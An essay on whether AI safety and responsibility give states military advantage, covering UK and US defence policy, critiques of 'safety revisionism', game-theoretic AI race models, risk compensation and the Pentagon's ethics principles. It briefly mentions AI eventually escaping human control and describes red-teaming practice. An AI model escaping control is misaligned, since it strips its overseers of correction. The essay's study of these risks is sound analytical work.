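# AI Safety and Responsibility as Instruments of State Power

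## What states claim when they call safe AI an advantage

Since about 2018, officials in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China have put forward some version of the argument that safe, reliable, explainable or ethical artificial intelligence (AI) makes a state stronger. According to this "advantage argument", a military that tests its AI carefully will fight better with it, keep the trust of its allies and have more say over the rules that other countries follow. Others in government believe that safety work takes time that a country in a race can't spare.

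In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence issued a directive on military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Its cover note says that teams that consider ethics early will see obstacles coming and "deliver military advantage", so the idea that ethics is a barrier to innovation "could not be further from the truth". By contrast, US Vice President JD Vance, who wanted power plants and chip factories instead, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about ...", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

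The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the British officials had particular military systems in mind and Vance was talking about industrial policy and the agenda of international summits. But an official deciding whether to spend six months on a test would get opposite advice from the two statements.

### Four different advantages

Governments tend to treat the expected benefits of safe AI as one. According to *Ministry of Defence publishes Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, by the trade association techUK, Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy aimed to give the country the world's most "effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence organisation for its size. Those adjectives cover at least four separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

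The most direct claim is that safe AI performs better in the field. The British ministry expects responsible development to produce "more robust, reliable, and effective" systems and so increase the country's military advantage. Suppose an army buys a ground robot designed for civilian roads. Under the British directive, the buyers must work out how military conditions differ from civilian ones and test the robot for any drop in performance. Tests might show that the robot loses its way in smoke, a failure that could do much more harm in battle than on a test range.

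Another claimed advantage is adoption, which depends on the people who have to use the system. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* opens with the problem that users don't trust algorithms that give no reasons for their output, and so don't use them even where they would help. An analyst whose software marks a vehicle in drone footage without giving a reason may go back to watching the footage unaided.

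Developers hesitate too. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the policy statement behind the later directive, promises to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. It argues that clear procedures for spotting safety, legal and ethical risks would give teams the confidence to try more. It compares AI to electricity: nobody planning a new ship begins by asking whether a ship with electricity can be safe, and engineers deal with the dangers in design, manufacture and use. The comparison makes responsibility a reason not to rule ideas out early, though the statement accepts that some concepts might prove impossible to deliver safely.

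Trust from allies and the public is a separate benefit. Before a British headquarters acts on a target list drawn up by an ally's software, it will want to know how the ally tested that software. Britain's defence ministry warned in 2022 that without the goodwill of its own personnel, allies and private partners, it risked slower innovation, lost chances to collaborate and weaker public consent. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a comparison of allied approaches from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, warns that emerging differences between them could become political or operational liabilities. According to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), the Japanese ministry's vision combines wider use of AI with ultimate human responsibility and with interoperability, the ability of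 allied forces to use their systems and data together.

The claim that safe AI brings influence over markets and international rules is the most geopolitical of the four. The plainest example is the European Union, whose policy papers speak of "creating EU global leadership in human-centric AI" (quoted in Schmid, Pham and Ferl, *Trust in artificial intelligence*, 2024). A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and may find it cheaper to build all its products that way. States can also seek influence through diplomacy. The United States issued a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and 50 other states had endorsed it by January 2024. Bode and Nadibaidze report in *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework* that some experts see the declaration as a way for Washington to promote its own vision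 in its competition with Beijing.

Different evidence would settle each claim. Trials can show whether a carefully tested system works better than a rushed one. Usage figures show adoption, though a force can adopt a bad system quickly. Trust should show in what allies share with each other, and influence should show in whose rules other countries copy. A state could gain influence from well-written principles without making its own weapons any safer.

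### What the technical words mean

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order on AI in national security, defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The conditions matter most, because software that learned to recognise vehicles from desert footage may be very reliable in a desert and close to useless in snow. Engineers call the conditions for which they designed a system its operational design domain. The British directive warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside that domain, or free of errors inside it.

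The American memorandum gives robustness, which includes how well the software copes with the snow, its own definition. The British principle of reliability also covers robustness and security. So an American and a British officer can agree that a system must be reliable but have different tests in mind. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, argue that missing definitions and poor data hold back the governance of military AI more than advanced weapons do.

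Explainability is how far a person can learn why a system produced a given output, such as whether software marked a truck because of its shape or because most trucks in the training footage stood on roads. Schmid and colleagues call a model interpretable to the extent that it makes sense to a human observer as it stands, and explainable if it actively clarifies its own workings, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. The British ministry concedes that for machine learning it can be difficult or impossible to explain an individual decision in terms a human would understand. It falls back on testing, since people can measure how often a system fails without knowing why. That is reasonable when the tests resemble the battlefield, but otherwise people have neither an explanation nor relevant statistics.

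Assurance is the testing, evaluation and documentation that give people grounds for relying on a system. The British directive has a fairly full recipe for it:

- Testers must try the AI across its whole operational design domain, including the edges, and must demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside it.
- After an update they must test the old behaviours as well as the new ones, because a model can lose skills when it learns from fresh data.
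- Once the system is in service, somebody must monitor both its performance and its surroundings.

Where AI replaces an older system or a human planner, its assessors may be able to argue that it is no riskier than what it replaces. Sometimes the assurance process is too uncertain, perhaps because the requirements are vague or the system is too complex. If that leaves too much risk, under the rules the ministry must not adopt the AI. This is in tension with the promise to enable rather than constrain.

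All of this work is supposed to produce justified confidence, which is trust that matches how well a system performs. If the vehicle-recognition software is right 95 times in 100 in clear weather and 60 times in 100 in haze, an operator with justified confidence acts on it quickly in clear weather and checks it in haze. An operator who trusts it equally in both will make bad mistakes in haze, and one who never trusts it wastes a good tool. A campaign that merely raised trust would therefore speed up adoption but could leave the force worse at its job.

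### Principles and practices

A principle states how things ought to be, while a safety practice is something people do that an outsider can check, such as a test, a review, a monitoring duty, a staffed office or a binding rule. One British principle is that "AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The matching practices include appointing a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major defence organisation and having each organisation's board send a top civil servant a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. Every major organisation has now appointed its officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. It is easier for an outsider to count these officers than to find out whether they have ever stopped anything.

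The gap appeared early in the United States. In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, which say its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* describes these principles as "not quite sufficient" for putting responsible AI into practice from development to operations. The Pentagon's 2022 implementation Pathway was meant to fix this.

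A state can have a real safety practice that doesn't cover every use of AI. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported that the British ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI output. This does not clearly breach the directive, which excludes common office tools when the material they produce carries little risk, and leaves users to check it. But it is debatable whether defence policy documents carry little risk.

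### Which documents bind anyone

The advantage argument appears in several kinds of document, which differ greatly in force. A strategy sets out aims. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), for example, includes both the pursuit of "strategic and operational advantage through AI" and "demonstrating trustworthiness", but officials break no rule if they fall short of either. A policy statement is slightly closer to daily work because it sets out principles and names the people responsible for them.

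A directive binds the staff of the organisation that issues it. The British directive uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice. Testing across the operational design domain is compulsory, while designing models so that people can interpret them is recommended. The cover note softens even the compulsory parts by describing the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state" and telling teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

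The American memorandum of June 2026 works similarly at a higher level. In it, the president ordered defence and intelligence chiefs to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. But the memorandum gives no one outside the government any right they could enforce in court.

Contracts bind suppliers, and they can strengthen or weaken safeguards. British teams must require AI suppliers to show that they are competent to deliver a product as dependable as its use demands. The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, ordered "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts in its January AI strategy, which stops suppliers from restricting uses that the law permits. Legislation would bind most firmly, but the EU's AI Act of 2024, the best-known AI statute, does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security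 purposes.

### How scholars have read the claims

Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher on military AI, treats responsible AI as a narrative that governments maintain in different places for different political ends. *Navigating Global Narratives of Responsible AI and Human-Machine Interaction* (2025) compares the dominant versions, from Australia, France, Britain and the United States, with counter-narratives from civil society and other states, especially in the Global South. The follow-up, *Responsible AI Governance* (2026), compares what France, Britain and the United States say with what they do, using strategies, policies and interviews with experts from the three countries. It presents responsible AI as a concept broad enough for each state to interpret in its own way, and urges readers to question the objectives behind those interpretations.

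In their earlier essay, Bode and Nadibaidze call responsible AI a "floating signifier", a phrase whose meaning depends on the interests of whoever interprets it. At the first international summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, most participants agreed that being responsible was important but not on how to achieve it. Bode and Nadibaidze argue that this vagueness suits states that prefer declarations and guidelines to a binding treaty.

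Schmid and colleagues coded 31 policy documents from China, the EU and the United States, published between 2015 and 2023, and found that all three sets present AI as a useful tool whose risks people can manage. The proposed remedies differ, with Chinese documents concentrating on technical flaws and predictability, American ones on testing and explanation, and European ones on human oversight. The documents treat trust as necessary because without it the public will not take up AI and the promised benefits will not arrive. More broadly, Schmid and colleagues argue that such policies also give governments "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are and where they stand in the world.

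That thesis is hard to test. The finding about manageable risk is stronger, and it matters to the advantage argument because a government can only promote safety as a strength if it believes safety is achievable. But only six of the 31 documents deal specifically with military AI, and a study of policy texts shows what governments promise, which may differ from what their armed forces do.

### Four questions for every case

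Distinguishing what a government promises from what it does requires four questions. The first is what advantage the government claims. A ministry that promises better performance in the field has failed if its systems don't work, even if many allies admire its principles.

The second is which practices received money, staff or binding force. A state that issues a principle without any of these has given up nothing.

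Every government favours safety when it requires no trade-off, so a government's priorities are clearest when safety work threatens a deadline. The January 2026 American strategy, for example, lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding.

Official language about safe AI can easily survive a change of government. Britain's five principles date from 2022, under Boris Johnson's Conservative government, as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, safe, responsible* web page records. The same principles reappear word for word in the directive of November 2024, issued under Labour. By October 2026 there was another new government, which *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) described as having "doubled down" on military AI. In the United States, President Trump blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy"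 in a June 2026 memorandum that replaced an earlier one, but its "Assurance" section calls for testing, evaluation and reliable systems. The same section also orders agencies to ensure that no company can switch off an AI system on which American forces depend.

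## Why the argument could spread safety practices, and why it could empty them

A government that promotes safe AI as a source of strength gives its officials a selfish reason to test it. That can be more dependable than a moral reason, since a general with no interest in ethics still wants weapons that work. But the selfish reason disappears when safety no longer brings an advantage, and the people who judge whether it does are often in a hurry.

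### Testing as a bargain

The case for the advantage argument begins with what happens when an AI system performs badly in war. The soldiers who depend on it learn to distrust it and stop using it. The force has then paid for equipment it doesn't use, and has gained nothing from the months it saved by skipping tests. If tests would have found the fault and cost less than the failure did, even a commander who cares only about winning should pay for them.

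Something close to this happened in Ukraine in 2024, when the country's security service, the SSU, gave up on Altius attack drones made by the American company Anduril. The drones lost communication under Russian jamming and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. Anduril maintained that its drones had hit a significant number of Russian targets. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps a database of AI incidents, collected reports of crashes in tests and combat under the title *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025).

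Altius-600M drones newly delivered to Taiwan have since hit every maritime target in live-fire tests, according to OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026). Both reports could easily be true, because a drone can perform perfectly on a range and still fail against an enemy who jams it. Or Anduril may have fixed the drone after it performed badly in Ukraine. In that case, combat served as part of the testing, and a military in a hurry could conclude that it should field systems early and learn from their failures. That approach is reasonable for cheap, uncrewed drones, but it would be dangerous for an air-defence system that might mistake airliners for bombers.

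The Ukrainian operators could see their drones miss, but many failures of military AI are harder to see, especially when the victims are on the other side. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), a paper from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes an algorithm the Israeli military used to estimate how many civilians a strike might affect. The algorithm counted the people in an area using data from nearby phone masts, with no allowance for flat batteries or children without phones. An officer who relied on a count that was too low would have had little reason to distrust it, because the strike would have gone ahead smoothly and the error would have harmed strangers.

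Distrust therefore gives developers a reason to prevent only the failures that users notice and suffer from. Because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is reason to doubt it, users will miss some of the failures that harm them.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can illustrate how much testing a military force would choose out of self-interest. Suppose the force is about to buy a targeting system and can choose no testing, standard testing that takes three months, or full testing that takes nine. The chance of a serious failure is 20 percent with no testing, 8 percent after standard testing and 5 percent after full testing. A failure does 100 units of harm to the force, through lost soldiers, equipment and missions, and another 200 units to civilians. Each month of delay does the force 1 unit of harm, because its soldiers have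 to fight on without the system.

The force's expected loss is the chance of failure times 100, plus the loss from delay. For standard testing, that is 0.08 × 100 + 3 × 1 = 11. Including losses to civilians raises the loss from a failure to 300 and the expected total to 0.08 × 300 + 3 × 1 = 27. The table also gives results for a loss of 6 per month of delay.

| Whose costs, and the price of a month | No testing | Standard testing | Full testing | Cheapest choice |
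|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force only, month costs 1 | 20 | 11 | 14 | Standard |
| Force and civilians, month costs 1 | 60 | 27 | 24 | Full |
| Force only, month costs 6 | 20 | 26 | 59 | None |
| Force and civilians, month costs 6 | 60 | 42 | 69 | Standard |

When a month counts as a loss of 1, the force chooses standard testing without any appeal to ethics. This is the strongest case for the advantage argument, because civilians' expected loss also falls, from 40 to 16, as a by-product. Full testing would be better for everyone taken together, but the force won't choose it because the extra six months would add 6 to its own losses and prevent only 3.

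When a month of delay means a loss of 6, perhaps because an enemy is about to attack, the force skips testing. With civilians counted, standard testing is still worth the delay but full testing no longer is, so urgency can be a good reason to test less. The force abandons testing once the monthly loss exceeds 4, whereas with civilians counted, testing is worthwhile until the loss reaches 12. Between those values, a force that follows its own interest will field an untested system that it should have tested.

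The technology is the same in all four rows. Someone who persuades the ministry to count a month as a loss of 6 instead of 1 changes its decision without changing the system, and that loss is much harder to measure than a drone's failure rate.

The example leaves out a lot. It assumes that the force knows the failure rates before deciding whether to test, but learning those rates is much of the reason to test. It treats the ninth month of delay as no worse than the first. It also assumes that the force uses the system equally often no matter how safe it is, which is probably wrong.

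It also assumes that civilian deaths do the force no harm. Real forces that kill civilians lose allies, anger voters and drive new recruits to the enemy. If the force bore more than half of the civilians' loss, it would choose full testing when a month cost 1. When a month cost 6, it would switch from no testing to standard testing if it bore more than a quarter of the loss. Making even an entirely selfish force bear part of the harm it does to others can therefore change how much it tests.

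### Promises made in public

In *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile*, Kamminga (2022) wrote that the Pentagon, by publishing its five ethical principles, had arguably forced itself to report on its progress and to answer for any gap between its principles and its practice. If it then fails through carelessness, a journalist, an auditor or a member of Congress can publicly point out that it also broke its commitment.

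Promises may also spread. NATO adopted similar principles in October 2021, and Britain followed. Kamminga expected that even countries with little interest in ethics might have to take it seriously if they depended on technology from states with such principles. The Pentagon could also insist that its suppliers make trustworthy and explainable products.

Kamminga was not very hopeful, though. The principles had no one to enforce them, and by September 2022 the Pentagon had said nothing publicly about putting them into practice. The best effort so far was a set of guidelines from its Defense Innovation Unit, which works with commercial technology companies. Kamminga acknowledged that a critic could dismiss the principles as ethics washing, the use of ethical language to gain approval without changing conduct, and thought that Britain's promise to "enable – rather than constrain" AI immediately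 weakened its ethics.

Kamminga's deeper worry was that AI ethics in defence was "little more than a by-product of fears about near-peer competition". A ministry that takes up ethics because of a rival can drop it for the same reason. This is a serious problem for the advantage argument, which recommends safety because it is useful in competition.

Still, a rule can stay in force after the motive behind it is gone. Once a ministry has written a test into its contracts and hired people to run it, someone has to decide to end it and may have to defend that decision, whereas a principle that never had a budget or staff can lapse without a decision.

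### How safe is safe enough

A promise can also lose its force when its words change meaning. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations are replacing the established methods and vocabulary of safety engineering with weaker ones, and justifying the change by citing a race with China. They call this "safety revisionism".

They draw a comparison with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and helped pioneer modern risk analysis, separated two jobs. Engineers work out how likely a machine is to hurt people and how badly, and society, through its representatives and regulators, decides how much risk it will tolerate. That tolerance sets the threshold above which somebody has to act.

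For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people already accept in everyday life, and a much lower target for designers. The upper limit isn't especially demanding, since it would allow 100 deaths a year in a city of a million. But it is useful because someone other than the builder can check a reactor against it.

Engineers also have thresholds for components. Under one common scale, the Safety Integrity Levels, a safety function at the lowest level may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed. At the highest level, it may fail at most once in 10,000 times.

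Engineers write a safety case to show that a system stays within its threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework for its most advanced models uses the safety case as a source of targets. A safety case should show that a system meets a target that was set elsewhere. Otherwise, the developer both sets the target and judges whether its own system meets it.

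They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, the term means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect intruders and respond. AI developers use it for probing a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting the safeguards. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may do well in such an exercise, but the exercise doesn't test whether it can tell an ambulance from an armoured car.

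An officer who has to approve a system might see "safety case" and "red-teamed" in the paperwork and wrongly assume that the system has met the usual military standards. Safety would then lose its content without anyone in government rejecting it. Khlaaf and Myers West connect JD Vance's remark about "hand-wringing" to the same confusion. Once people took "safety" to mean speculation about what future models might intend, a politician could mock it and call for reliable power plants in the same speech, even though safety engineering helps make power plants reliable.

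Defenders of the newer methods can fairly reply that engineers know what a reactor is for and can list the ways its valves fail, while a general-purpose language model may be used both to draft emails and to summarise intercepted messages. Tests of its broad abilities can therefore give a useful warning before anyone has settled on a use. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves accept that such tests can be constructive when combined with systematic safety methods, and that agreeing on thresholds could take years or decades. Armed forces will be buying AI in the meantime.

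They go too far, I would say, in one respect that matters to commanders.

They reject human performance as a benchmark for military AI because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. But a commander choosing between software and an exhausted analyst needs to know which makes fewer serious mistakes, even if the mistakes differ.

A threshold also works differently from the sums in the worked example. If a parliament ruled that no targeting system with a failure risk above 5 percent could enter service, the force would have to do full testing whether a month cost 1 or 6. That protects civilians from officials who overestimate the urgency. But when a month really does cost 6, full testing costs everyone together 69, compared with 42 for standard testing.

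Khlaaf and Myers West are hostile to talk of a race, but they too argue from national advantage. They warn that hasty adoption "may be precisely what disadvantages US military and technological capabilities against China", partly because commercial models bring new weaknesses that an enemy could attack. They agree that safety makes a state stronger but object to who currently gets to define it.

### The price of a month

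Much of the political argument about AI regulation is about how damaging delay is. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security should decide whether to regulate, then asks whether deregulation would deliver the three things its supporters promise.

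One promise is that giving up safeguards will secure a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too fast for that, citing figures from 2025 according to which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Giving up safeguards for a lead that disappears within a year or so seems unwise. But the same figures support the opposing argument nearly as well. If a rival is only two percent behind, a six-month pause might let it take the lead, and even a short lead could matter a great deal if a war broke out during it.

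Supporters of deregulation also promise faster innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create electric-car makers such as Tesla and BYD. This is plausible for some rules, but much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, and car makers had decades to adapt. A defence ministry can learn little from this evidence about whether a nine-month test is worth the delay.

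Abiri's case is strongest on the last promise, greater security. Without safeguards, AI could help hostile states spread disinformation, then help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually escape human control. These dangers cross borders, so the country that removed the safeguards would suffer too. A government could still object that its own restraint won't stop a rival from creating the same dangers.

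Economists have tried to work out when that objection holds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies that each gain from reaching very advanced AI first but bear only part of the risk that their speed adds. In Gan's main scenario, an illustration rather than a forecast, the racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on the pace of research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

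Safety work without a limit on speed doesn't work very well in this model either. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent. Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but lets them develop AI as fast as they like, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Audits are a real safety practice and can lower the risk, but each company still gains as much from hurrying as before.

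Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are less pessimistic about self-interest. In their model, two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better by changing course. Both can then hold back without a government order. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

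Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, openness about capabilities would have a benefit that a single armed force would not count in its own calculations, though armed forces are among the most secretive organisations. A government might also lead by example. A working paper publicised by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy found that a state-backed project that put safety before speed could make private rivals more careful.

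Real people may respond less to danger than the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately, but added to their chance of a setback if they went on to win or tie. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

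Participants facing a maximum of 90 percent were no more cautious than those facing 60. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. Falling behind also seemed to matter, though that result was less consistent. The participants were volunteers in a game, not defence ministries, and the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model hurts both sides. Still, the experiment gives some support to the fear that officials who constantly hear they are losing a race will pay less attention to failure rates.

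### Lawful, reliable and still wrong

Even if a state resisted all this pressure, tested its systems fully and met a publicly agreed threshold, Elke Schwarz, a scholar of the ethics of war, would still object. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, a September 2026 essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, Schwarz argues that the debate about responsible military AI has narrowed to legal compliance and technical function. People ask whether a system satisfies international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and how to turn responsibility into requirements for designers. Schwarz considers this work important but points out that "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical".

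The word "responsibility" comes from the Latin for pledging something in return. For Schwarz it describes a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to the people it affects and treat them as humans rather than data points. A checklist can't easily capture that relation, so a loose label such as "responsible AI" risks stripping ethical thought about war of its substance. Schwarz would rather ask whether current conduct is likely to lead to a more violent future. The worked example leaves out this concern because it counts only failures, and a weapon that works as intended can still make wars more frequent.

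Lukas Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) is probably the best reply. Filler agrees that reliability is no substitute for moral judgement. An algorithm that learned from cities may reliably mark behaviour as hostile that is ordinary civilian life in the countryside. But Filler denies that AI by its nature leaves nobody accountable, and argues that where nobody is accountable, an institution has caused this by choice or neglect. The US Navy holds a captain responsible for a negligent collision that happens while she is asleep in her cabin, and an army can likewise hold a commander responsible for what software does.

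A system that logs the information it considered and the options it rejected helps with this by giving investigators more evidence than a tired officer's memory would. Filler also points out that a commander who turns down a well-constrained AI system that would have spared civilians has accepted avoidable deaths, so refusing to use AI is not automatically innocent.

The two writers differ mainly over whether compliance supports moral judgement or displaces it, and the answer surely varies by institution. The log that helps a court assign blame can also help an officer feel that the software authorised the strike, an effect Filler compares to a "moral car wash". Schwarz's question about future violence is harder to audit than a test result, but part of it can be analysed, namely whether states use a weapon more once it becomes safer.

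### When safer systems do more harm

Risk compensation means taking more risk, or using something more, because it has become safer. The expected number of failures is the failure rate per use multiplied by the number of uses. Suppose a force flies 1,000 missions a year with a drone that fails on 2 percent of them, or 20 missions. If engineers halve the failure rate to 1 percent, and commanders come to trust the drone and fly 3,000 missions a year, failures rise to 30.

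This is not necessarily a bad trade-off. The 2,000 extra missions may replace artillery fire that would have killed more people, or they may be strikes that nobody would have ordered before. But the increase is a problem for the advantage argument, in which greater use is one of the promised benefits. Britain's defence ministry hopes to give its teams confidence, and that confidence could increase use enough to cancel out the gain in safety.

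*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that something similar can happen even between rational states that both fear a disaster. In its model, two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each has a level of knowledge, K, from 1 to 3, which may rise after every round. In each round a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology whose capability, C, can't exceed K. A state is more likely to win with a more capable version.

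A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. Below that level, the risk depends on the difference between K and C. The risk of disaster is δ₀ if a state deploys the most powerful version available, and a smaller δ₁ if it holds back by one level. Each state loses 1 in a disaster. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures enmity, or how much each state would mind the other's victory.

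When δ₀ is high, both states may prefer the weaker and safer version. Once research lowers δ₀ far enough, each would rather gamble on the powerful version, and the overall risk of disaster jumps. Stafford and colleagues prove that this happens between evenly matched states when δ₁ is low enough and the weaker version works moderately well. The jump occurs even in the safest equilibrium, so it does not depend on the two states coordinating badly.

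In one of their numerical cases, e is 0.3, δ₁ is 5 percent, and each state has a one-in-four chance of learning more after each round. The powerful version fails harmlessly 5 percent of the time and the weaker one 50 percent of the time, and after a harmless failure the rival gets its turn. If two states are level at K = 2 and δ₀ is 23 percent, both can hold back, and the overall risk of disaster across the rounds is about 9 percent.

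If safety research then cuts δ₀ to 19 percent, both states switch to the powerful version, and the overall risk becomes roughly 0.19 + 0.05 × 0.19, or 20 percent. The race is now more than twice as dangerous as it was at the start, even though the technology is safer. Research would have to cut δ₀ to about 8 percent to bring the risk back to its original level.

The effect depends on the states having held back. According to the public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, efforts to make those technologies safer will be "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation". Bitter enemies may already be using the most powerful versions they have, in which case making them safer simply lowers the risk. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between states that are only moderately hostile, although hostility never makes the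 race safer.

Stafford and colleagues suggest fully autonomous weapons as a possible case. Writing in 2022, they observed that the major military powers had refrained from fielding these weapons because they feared civilian deaths or accidental escalation. Partial progress on safety might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough while substantial risks remained. They conclude that researchers might sometimes do better to delay sharing safety results with rival powers, or to work on making a less powerful alternative safer.

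States still have reason to test their systems. Unlike the states in the model, real states often don't know the risks they are taking, and a test can reveal that a system is more dangerous than its users believed. They would then use it less, and risk compensation would benefit civilians. Safety work becomes dangerous when it raises confidence and use faster than it reduces failures. A ministry that publishes only its failure rate per mission could truthfully report an improvement every year while its systems, used more often, killed more people by mistake.

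## The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, 2018 to 2024

The Pentagon took up the language of ethical AI soon after a supplier decided to leave one of its AI projects because employees objected to military work. In 2017 the Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage, because its analysts couldn't watch all of it. Google supplied some of the software. When Google's employees found out in early 2018, more than 3,000 signed a letter declaring that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse, and a week later it published AI principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

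Maven carried on with other contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, still gave it as an example of what military AI does in its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. But the walkout showed how much the Pentagon depended on people it didn't command. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) contrasts AI, which is mostly funded by commercial companies and aimed at civilian customers, with other military technologies, which firms developed with federal money for military needs. A company like Google could turn the Pentagon down without missing the revenue, and engineers with plenty of other job offers could push it to do so.

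### A strategy with ethics in it

The department adopted its first AI strategy that same summer and published a summary in February 2019. MeriTalk listed the strategy's five approaches: delivering AI for key missions, building a common technical foundation, training a workforce, working with companies and allies, and "leading in military ethics and AI safety". Ethics and safety come last in the summary's table of contents and take up about two of its 17 pages. The plans included campaigning for global guidelines on military AI, which the United States later pursued through its 2023 political declaration.

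In the summary, officials also warned that without AI the country would have "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people", weaker alliances and less access to markets. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) noted that President Trump's executive order on AI, issued the day before, had not named China, whereas the Pentagon wrote of a "destabilizing" Chinese threat. An engineer who read the summary would have found two reasons to help the military, its promise to behave responsibly and the danger from China.

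The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* suggested that the summary was a response both to critics who thought the Pentagon took too little care over the risks of AI in weapons and to critics who thought it was not aggressive enough. The argument that ethics makes a military stronger is convenient for the Pentagon because, if that is true, it doesn't have to choose between them.

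### The five principles

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, drafted the department's ethical principles. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, formerly the executive chairman of Google. The board published its recommendations in October 2019 after consulting companies, academics and the public for 15 months, so the consultation must have begun about a month after Google's announcement. The department adopted five principles in February 2020. Its press release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, tied them to the strategy's aim for the American military to lead in AI ethics.

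In slightly shortened form, they are:

- **Responsible:** staff exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and auditors can examine its methods, data sources and documentation.
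- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** staff can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The department softened at least one phrase, changing the board's call for deliberate steps to "avoid" unintended bias to "minimize". The weaker word may be more honest, since nobody knows how to remove all bias from a system that learned from real data. But it also makes the promise harder to break, because almost any effort counts as a deliberate step to minimise bias. An auditor can more easily check a concrete requirement, such as whether a system has an off switch.

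### Did ethics attract suppliers?

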